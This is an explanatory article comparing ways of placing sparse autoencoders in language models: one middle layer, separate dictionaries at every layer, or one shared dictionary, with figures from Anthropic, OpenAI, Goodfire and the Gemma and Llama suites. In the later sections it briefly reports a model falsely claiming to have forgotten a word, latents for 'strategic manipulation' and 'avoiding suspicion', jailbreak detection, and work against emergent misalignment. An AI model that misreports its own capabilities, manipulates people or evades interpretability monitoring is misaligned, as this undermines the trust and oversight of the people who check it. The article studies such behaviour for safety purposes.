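# Where to place sparse autoencoders in a transformer: one layer, every layer, or one dictionary for all layers

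## What a sparse autoencoder reads, and why its position matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Its input is a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations that mean little individually, and it reconstructs that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction matches something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

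A large language model has dozens of layers, and the activations differ after each one. Whoever trains an SAE therefore has to pick one or more layers before seeing any results, and that choice limits what the SAE can find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, makes the more general claim that where a method takes its activations from determines which part of a feature it can examine. A feature here is a property that the language model itself represents.

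### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. In each layer, an attention sublayer first brings in information from other token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) sublayer processes each position separately. Both sublayers read the stream through a linear projection and add their results to it without overwriting what was there.

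After layer $\ell$, then, the stream at a given token is a sum:

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (a_i + m_i)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_i$ the attention output of layer $i$ and $m_i$ its MLP output. The formula is exact, though the terms are not independent of one another: layer 6 computes its output from $x_5$, which already contains everything layers 1 to 5 wrote.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. An SAE at layer 20 can therefore detect something layer 3 wrote, provided no layer in between has cancelled it, but not what layer 21 will add. The SAE reads only the total, so its output doesn't show which layer contributed what.

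The individual coordinates of the stream don't help in finding features. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 117 to mean anything. The stream also has to carry information from many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

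### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for how so many features fit in one activation space combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a feature as a direction in that space, and the length along the direction gives the feature's strength. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so they overlap a little, and an active feature makes the features it overlaps with look faintly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this interference and argues that a network can tolerate it when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent most of the time.

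The paper's opening example has five features and two dimensions. The five feature directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two features farther round give negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62 before the subtraction, while the active features have readings of only 0.19 each because they partly cancel each other. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

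An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It is based on the assumption that every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and training is meant to find those directions from examples alone.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The network has one hidden layer. Following Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers and let the hidden layer have $n$ units, with $n$ larger than $d$. The encoder and decoder are

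$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each hidden unit is a latent. Its entry in $z$ is its activation, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary. Many papers also call latents "features", which is unfortunate because it is usually disputed whether a given latent has captured a real feature of the model.

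Training has to reward accuracy and sparsity together. The older recipe adds a penalty on the summed activations, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of the directions, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty also pushes every activation toward zero, including those that should be large, a problem called shrinkage.

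Gao and colleagues use a TopK rule instead. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Removing the penalty also removes the shrinkage it causes, and the trainer can set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

A miniature example shows the parts at work. Let the stream have three dimensions and the dictionary six latents, with the offsets at zero. The vector $(1.3, 2.2, 0.6)$ comes in. The encoder gives latent 1 an activation of 2, latent 4 an activation of 1, and the other four nothing. Latent 1 has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and latent 4 has $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, so

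$$\hat{x} = 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$$

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the third, which gives a squared error of 0.05. Under TopK with $k = 2$, this squared error is the whole loss. The L1 form of the loss would add $3\lambda$.

Comparisons between SAEs rest on a handful of measures, most of which one can read off this example.

- The *expansion factor* is $n/d$, here 6/3 = 2. Real dictionaries go much wider: a factor of 64 on a 512-dimensional stream gives 32,768 latents.
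- *L0* is the number of latents active on one vector, here 2. A TopK rule fixes it at $k$. Under an L1 penalty it varies from token to token, and papers give the average.
- The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If vectors in the miniature model lie at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, the FVU is 0.05/5, or 1 percent. The division matters for any comparison between layers, because vectors at different layers can differ in length and a raw error would count the long ones more heavily.
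- The *loss increase* tests the reconstruction inside the model. The researcher puts $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. If its cross-entropy (the standard measure of prediction error) goes from 3.0 to 3.1, the loss increase is 0.1.
- A *dead latent* is one that has not fired over a long stretch of text, commonly ten million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and compute and represent nothing, so a dictionary's nominal size can flatter it.

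FVU and loss increase can rank reconstructions differently, because a small error along a direction that later layers rely on can do more harm than a larger error elsewhere. Some papers report the fraction of loss recovered, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from zeroing the activations. Gao and colleagues rightly distrust this measure for the residual stream, because zeroing the stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

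None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by keeping one latent for each, without explaining anything.

### When one feature spans several layers

A feature may not be there to find at the layer the SAE reads. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic believe that large models have many features "smeared" across layers, because training puts little pressure on a model to build a feature in one particular layer. They call this cross-layer superposition, where one feature is spread over the outputs of several layers and no single layer's output shows it cleanly.

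Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain how two layers can share a single step of computation. Layers 5 and 6, for example, both read from the residual stream and add to it. They are sequential only because layer 6 can also read what layer 5 has just written. Where layer 6 doesn't use that output, the two layers work in parallel, almost like two halves of one wider layer. When a computation needs only one step, a model with spare layers can split that step between them.

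A toy case makes the trouble visible. Take two dimensions of the stream, empty before layer 5, and three unrelated features, of which at most one is active at a time. Layers 5 and 6 each write part of every feature:

| Active feature | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes | Stream after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A calendar date | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| A comment in code | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

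An SAE trained on the output of layer 5 gets the same vector for sarcasm and for dates, so at best it can learn one latent that fires on both. Anyone who inspected that latent would wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish the two. An SAE trained on the output of layer 6 would merge sarcasm with code comments. In the residual stream after layer 6, the outputs of both layers have been added together, so the three vectors are all different and three latents can separate them.

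Templeton and colleagues give this argument for reading the residual stream rather than the output of a single sublayer, but they also describe its limit. The sum includes only the layers below the reading point, so an SAE on the stream after layer 5 would still confuse sarcasm with dates. Wherever the SAE is placed before the very end, some features may still be incomplete until later layers. Templeton and colleagues consider this problem fundamental, but how common it is remains unknown. There is also little theory about it. Within one layer, one can compare the number of features with the number of dimensions, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* finds no published bound on capacity for features represented jointly across several layers.

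A feature can also persist across many layers because one layer writes it and no later layer removes it. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, mentions persistence, joint construction by parallel MLPs, and features that emerge through successive stages of inference. Whether a feature persists or is jointly constructed affects where to put an SAE. A feature that merely persists is visible at every layer it passes through, so one well-placed SAE would catch it and a second would only find it again. A jointly constructed feature may be unreadable until the last contributing layer has written its part.

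### One dictionary or many

A model with $L$ layers has three main options. A single-site SAE reads one layer; Anthropic's dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet are the best-known example. Per-layer SAEs are $L$ dictionaries trained separately, so nothing connects latent 40 at layer 5 to latent 40 at layer 6. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) introduced the multi-layer SAE, which is one dictionary for all $L$ layers. It takes the vector from each layer as a separate training example, so the same latent can fire at any depth. With 24 layers and 30,000 latents per dictionary, the per-layer set has 720,000 latents, while the single-site and multi-layer SAEs have 30,000 each.

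The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, computes one set of latent activations from several layers and reconstructs all of those layers from it. Other designs do not aim to reconstruct activations layer by layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the sparse features of each layer to predict those of the next, working backward from the model's output.

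Three questions separate the main options. One is how much a dictionary at one layer misses. A middle layer might hold most of what matters if most features persist across layers, but it won't if models delete many features along the way, or build many of them late or in pieces. That layer's FVU won't reveal the gaps, because it measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the vector it is given.

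Placement also affects how much computation is needed. Covering every layer with separate dictionaries takes $L$ training runs, which may learn the same features repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three features. Two persist through five layers, and the model forms the third from them partway up, and it lasts for three layers. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents to describe these three features. A shared dictionary might remove the duplicates, but it also has to process $L$ vectors for every token, so fewer latents don't necessarily mean less computation.

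Tracking a feature across layers with separate dictionaries requires deciding which latent at layer 9 corresponds to which latent at layer 8. A multi-layer SAE avoids this step because it uses the same latents at every layer, but this works only if a feature keeps roughly the same direction as it moves through the model. If the direction changes from layer to layer (representation drift), one persistent feature could appear as a series of different latents, each active for a layer or two, and look as though it had not persisted.

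## One large dictionary at a middle layer

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents, 32 times as many as the smallest. With the same total number of latents, Anthropic could have trained a dictionary of the smallest size at each of 32 places in the model. Templeton and colleagues instead put all the latents at one layer. The argument for this is that a well-chosen layer contains most of the features a researcher wants to find, and that a small dictionary captures only the common ones, whichever layer it is trained on.

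This work dates from May 2024 and its model is now several generations old, but papers from 2026 still cite it to justify their choice of layer.

### Why the middle of the residual stream

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model and give three reasons. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so an SAE on it takes less compute to train and run. Using the stream also eases the problem of cross-layer superposition. Finally, they expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features.

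Only the expectation about abstract features favors the middle layer specifically. An SAE on the residual stream takes the same compute at any depth, and cross-layer superposition is a reason to go deeper, because the stream at a later layer contains the output of more layers. Templeton and colleagues support the expectation about abstract features by citing earlier work, not by comparing layers in Claude 3 Sonnet.

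The researchers found latents for abstract concepts at the middle layer, which is consistent with their reasons for choosing it. One latent fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on images of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE on text alone. Another fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, and on division by zero, but doesn't fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence. These latents also affect the later layers. When the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the code-error latent strongly negative, the model predicted the output of a buggy program as though the bug weren't there.

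Most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary did not closely duplicate any neuron in the layers below, although the SAE was trained on the summed stream. They compared a random sample of latents with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

The best evidence for reading from the middle layer comes from a short prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete the words "John feels". The researchers estimated how far each latent pushed the model toward "sad" rather than "happy". They multiplied the latent's activation by the rate at which the difference between the two words' scores changes along the latent's direction. One of the top two latents fires when someone expresses a need to be alone, and the other fires on expressions of sadness.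 Setting latents to zero one at a time gave the same top two. So the middle of the residual stream contains both the gist of John's remark and the beginnings of the answer. An SAE near the input would presumably miss the inference, and an SAE near the output might miss what the model inferred it from. This one hand-picked prompt shows that the middle layer is informative, but not whether another layer would have been more so.

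### What the compute buys

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on this layer. In each of them, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, and the reconstruction explains at least 65 percent of the variance, so the FVU is 0.35 or lower. They differ most in how many latents died:

| Latents | Dead | Still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
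| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Because of dead latents, one wide dictionary can have fewer live latents than several small ones with the same total width. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as its smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. If Anthropic had instead trained the smallest dictionary at 32 layers, with the same 2 percent death rate, it would have had nearly 33 million live latents, though many would have been duplicates. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and OpenAI's work on GPT-4 soon confirmed this.

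To decide how wide to make a dictionary and how long to train it, they fitted a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a training run's loss to its compute. Every training vector passes through an encoder and a decoder whose sizes both grow with the number of latents. With the input dimension and batch size fixed, the cost of a run is therefore

$$C \propto n \times S$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $S$ the number of training steps. The researchers never show the SAE the same data twice, so $S$ also measures how much data the run uses. A fixed budget forces a choice: a very wide dictionary gets too little training, while a narrow one soon has no latents left for anything new.

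Templeton and colleagues varied both $n$ and $S$ to find the lowest loss at each compute budget. That loss falls approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. The best values of $n$ and $S$ also grow as power laws. Because $n$ grows somewhat faster, slightly more of any increase in compute should go to width than to data. They used the fit to set the number of steps for their largest run.

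The loss here is the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 5$. A low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that there is no principled measure of a dictionary's quality and that a scaling law for the loss may not track it. Evidence that a wider dictionary is worth the extra compute therefore has to come from the latents themselves.

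### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary capture finer detail. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the largest has eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting, and how much it adds to anyone's understanding is debatable. Other latents in the wider dictionaries have no counterpart in the smallest. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest has nothing related.

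Templeton and colleagues then tested directly whether the dictionaries had latents for specific concepts. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on its last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. The model can list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary.

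Frequency turned out to predict which concepts get a latent. The researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text resembling the SAE's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a latent was similar across the categories, and for all three dictionaries it was slightly below

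$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $n_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. For the smallest, it is about one in a million.

This is the strongest argument for using the whole budget at one site. The largest dictionary probably has a latent for a concept that appears once in five million tokens, and the smallest probably doesn't. Training a dictionary of the smallest size at each of 32 layers is unlikely to help, because the concept is equally rare in the text whichever layer the dictionary is trained on. This is an extrapolation, since Templeton and colleagues measured the threshold only at the middle layer, but the explanation doesn't depend on depth.

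The same finding suggests that an SAE needs about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If it also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times data, so it grows as the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, a factor of 83, would take about 7,000 times the compute.

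A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction by several broader latents. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the SAE's training data or the model's, because the researchers trained the SAE on text much like the model's. If it depends on the SAE's data, someone who cares about rare chemistry could train the SAE on more chemistry text and get those latents without the extra width.

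### What Anthropic concedes

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied, and they have no way to estimate the total. They believe that finding every feature at every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did, which they call untenable. They hope for SAEs that need less compute, perhaps by using only part of the dictionary on each token, or for SAEs that learn rare features from less data.

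That concession counts against using a single site to build a complete inventory of features, since even the middle layer's full set is already out of reach. It is no better as an argument for covering more layers, because each added layer has its own many rare features, which take more compute to capture. Full coverage takes a lot of compute even on small models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but covered only the first nine layers of the residual stream in the 8-billion-parameter model.

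Cross-layer superposition is the more awkward concession, because no amount of extra width at the middle layer recovers a feature that later layers complete.

The SAE's training text included no conversations in the format that Claude is fine-tuned on. The SAE still learned a latent that seems to represent the idea of an assistant, and setting that latent to a negative value made the model answer more like a human. But by the frequency rule, a concept that appears mainly in chats with an assistant would have been unlikely to get a latent.

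### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's publication, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They too chose a single layer of the residual stream, but five-sixths of the way through the model instead of halfway. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features, but that the very last layers would be too specialised for predicting the next token.

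The evidence for placing the dictionary five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Early dictionaries on its last layer looked worse than dictionaries on layer 8, three-quarters of the way through by the paper's count. This supports avoiding the very end, but it doesn't show that five-sixths is better than one-half in GPT-4. The two laboratories' choices remain educated guesses about different models.

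Gao and colleagues had a much smaller share of dead latents than Anthropic. They started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to help reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7 percent of the 16 million latents died, which left about 15 million alive. That is more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which had twice as many latents in total.

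They also fitted a formula for the normalised reconstruction error, which is the FVU, of their GPT-4 dictionaries. It depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Widening the dictionary shrinks only the first of the two exponential terms, because the second does not contain $n$. With $k = 32$, the predicted error is 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36 for a dictionary of one million latents and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for one of 16 million. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor on the error, and suspect that some of the activations' content has little structure for an SAE to learn.

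Making the dictionary sixteen times wider explains only six more percentage points of variance, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to the value of width, because a concept that appears once in ten million tokens hardly affects an average over all tokens. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary until it stops improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary's width. Compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, so total compute grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$, and a dictionary sixteen times wider takes about a hundred times the compute. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest dictionary that far. They also warn that the exponent for tokens has to rise eventually, or each latent would have almost no data to learn from. Total compute would then grow at a rate closer to the $n^2$ that follows from Anthropic's assumption.

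When the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. The fraction of loss recovered is 98.2 percent for the same dictionary, but Gao and colleagues distrust this measure. They also report that many of the activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning. At a fixed $k$, a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error.

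### What researchers do with single-site dictionaries

The compute needed to train a large dictionary is easier to justify if many people reuse it. Templeton and colleagues point out that the dictionary only has to be trained once, after which finding a relevant latent usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. A linear probe, the usual alternative, is a direction fitted to labelled examples of one concept, so each new concept may need a new dataset. A dictionary can also reveal things nobody thought to look for. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer can't do this. A latent for internal conflict was among those active just before the reply, and raising its activation made Claude reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget it.

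Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a product on this idea. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and mapped the latents at one intermediate layer. Customers could use them through Ember, an online service. Goodfire said its early users included Rakuten and Apollo Research. The company then released the dictionaries in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The dictionary for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. The one for the 8B model reads layer 19 of 32, and Goodfire reports an L0 of 91.

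The Llama 3.1 8B dictionary is much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. It has 65,536 latents, an expansion factor of 16, and Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. If Anthropic's frequency rule applies to Llama, a concept that appears less than once in about 65,000 tokens of such conversation would probably have no latent. Coverage of rare concepts was the main reason to accept the limits of a single layer, and this dictionary doesn't provide it.

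Some uses don't need that coverage. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use Goodfire's layer-19 dictionary to detect inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The idea is that an unfamiliar input will be hard to reconstruct, or will need many latents that seldom fire. Their score for an activation vector $x$ adds the two signs together:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

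Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which that latent fires. A latent that fires on one example in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, compared with 2.2 for a latent that fires on one in ten.

To test the idea, Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With errors in 5 percent of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and the number of active latents at layer 19 rose as errors increased. Successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training, also stood out as unfamiliar, and the team used the directions involved to fine-tune the model against such prompts. The detector classified inputs consistently whichever layer supplied the scores, so one layer is enough for a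 property that shows up throughout the model.

For steering and fine-tuning, the dictionary must contain the relevant latent at the chosen layer. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The method freezes an SAE already trained on one layer and penalises selected latents at that layer during fine-tuning. It does not directly use the SAE's reconstruction, so missing latents do little harm as long as the dictionary contains the ones behind the bad behaviour.

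*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steers a model's personality traits with an SAE on layer 19 of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B. It justifies this choice by claiming that tests on GPT-2 small and Claude 3 Sonnet both found the best results 60 to 70 percent of the way through, but the original papers don't support this. Templeton and colleagues chose the halfway point of Claude 3 Sonnet by reasoning rather than testing, and Gao and colleagues used a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. It is better to select the layer on held-out data for the task at hand, as Suresh and colleagues advise.

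Anthropic still uses SAEs to examine its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was its first safety report to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find the latents that mattered to the model's behaviour, much as Templeton and colleagues did for John's mood. The latents include ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

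By this stage, reading the output had also become difficult. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. Giving more layers their own dictionaries would add more activations to read. One remedy the post describes is to average the residual stream over each conversation turn, so that the SAE reads one vector per turn instead of one per token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead turns activations into ordinary text, on the grounds that the outputs of SAEs and similar tools "don't speak for themselves".

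## A separate dictionary at every layer

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) appeared three months before Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and took the opposite approach. Bloom trained twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, and put them all online. Each has about 25,000 latents, an expansion factor of 32, and Bloom trained each on 300 million tokens with the same settings. Only the layer varies, so the set also gives a rough measurement of how the layers differ:

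| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Latents alive | Loss with reconstruction inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 19 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

The unmodified model's loss is 3.3. Bloom's SAE for layer 0 reads the stream before any layer has written to it, so it only has to reconstruct embeddings, and 12 active latents are nearly enough to do that. At layer 8, 65 active latents explain less of the variance than 12 do at layer 0. The loss column should be read with some caution, because a commenter who re-evaluated two of the SAEs got much higher losses, though another reader's results were closer to Bloom's.

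Part of the rise in L0 comes from the training recipe. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient $\lambda$ at every layer, but the vectors in GPT-2's residual stream get longer with depth. If the vectors at one layer are $c$ times as long as those at another, the loss becomes

$$\|cx - c\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|cz\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right)$$

The same $\lambda$ therefore penalizes activations $c$ times less strongly, as Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom. A weaker penalty should improve reconstruction, but the variance explained falls at every step until layer 10. So the later layers seem harder for a dictionary of this size to reconstruct, and at equal L0 the gap between early and late layers would probably be wider than in the table.

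Any sparsity level shared by all layers is therefore a compromise. With $k = 50$ everywhere, layer 0 would have four times as many active latents as it needs to explain 99 percent of the variance, and layer 8 would have fewer than the 65 it uses to explain 92.57 percent. A shared width is also a compromise, because a fifth of the latents at layer 0 are dead and none are dead from layer 6 on. For this reason, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for the set, suggests larger dictionaries for later layers. Someone who trains a separate dictionary at each layer can choose the sparsity and width that suit that layer.

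### What the large suites contain

Researchers have since built suites of this kind for much larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) does the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and adds transcoders at every layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its latents describe what the MLP computes. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the Google suite to five Gemma 3 models, also with transcoders at every layer.

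The widths below are for the residual stream, with K standing for 1,024 and M for about a million:

| Suite | Model | Widths at every layer | Largest width, at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | 16K, 64K | 1M at 3 layers |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 16K, 128K | 1M at 3 layers |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, 46 layers | none | 128K at 3 layers |
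| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | 32K, 128K | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K, 256K | 1M at 4 layers |

The last column shows that even teams that cover every layer train very wide dictionaries at only a few sites. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents across over 400 SAEs, and Anthropic trained about as many latents at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If Anthropic's frequency rule carries over to Gemma, a dictionary with 128K latents will usually lack a latent for any concept that appears less than once in about 131,000 tokens.

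The suites also tune each layer less than they could. Lieberum and colleagues do fix the scaling problem in Bloom's set by dividing the activations at each site by a constant so that their mean squared length is one, because the raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude. They also release several sparsity levels for each combination of layer, site and width, more than 2,000 SAEs in all, so users can choose among them. But He and colleagues train with $k = 50$ at every layer of Llama, then replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold so that 50 latents are active on average instead of on every token. McDougall and colleagues aim for an L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target.

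More suites followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-wise SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists a dictionary from this suite on its *qwen3.5-9b* (2026) page, with 64K latents at layer 15. A smaller project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has an SAE with 40,960 latents for each of its model's 64 layers. These SAEs are unlikely to be much use outside programming, because they trained on only 110 million tokens of code per layer, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens of general text for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but still released its second suite.

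### Choosing a layer for the task

A full suite lets users postpone the choice of layer until they have a task. Suresh and colleagues advise selecting the layer on held-out data, which requires dictionaries at several layers. Someone with only Goodfire's layer-19 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B can't find out whether layer 12 would have worked better.

Bloom's examples give some idea of what changes with depth. At layer 2, one latent fires on the letter "c" where the tokenizer has split it from the rest of a word. A layer-5 latent fires on what someone is thanking or apologising for, and one at layer 10 fires on violence and conflict. These examples are hand-picked, and layer 2 also has a latent that promotes the first names of presidents, so they don't show a neat progression from spelling to meaning.

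Testing every layer can also reveal exceptions that a dictionary at a single layer would miss. He et al. applied SAEs trained on the base Llama model to its chat-tuned version, and all but the two on the last layer worked about as well as before. With the wider dictionary at layer 15, loss increased by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model, but the second figure was measured on chat data and may be lower only because chat is less sensitive to small errors.

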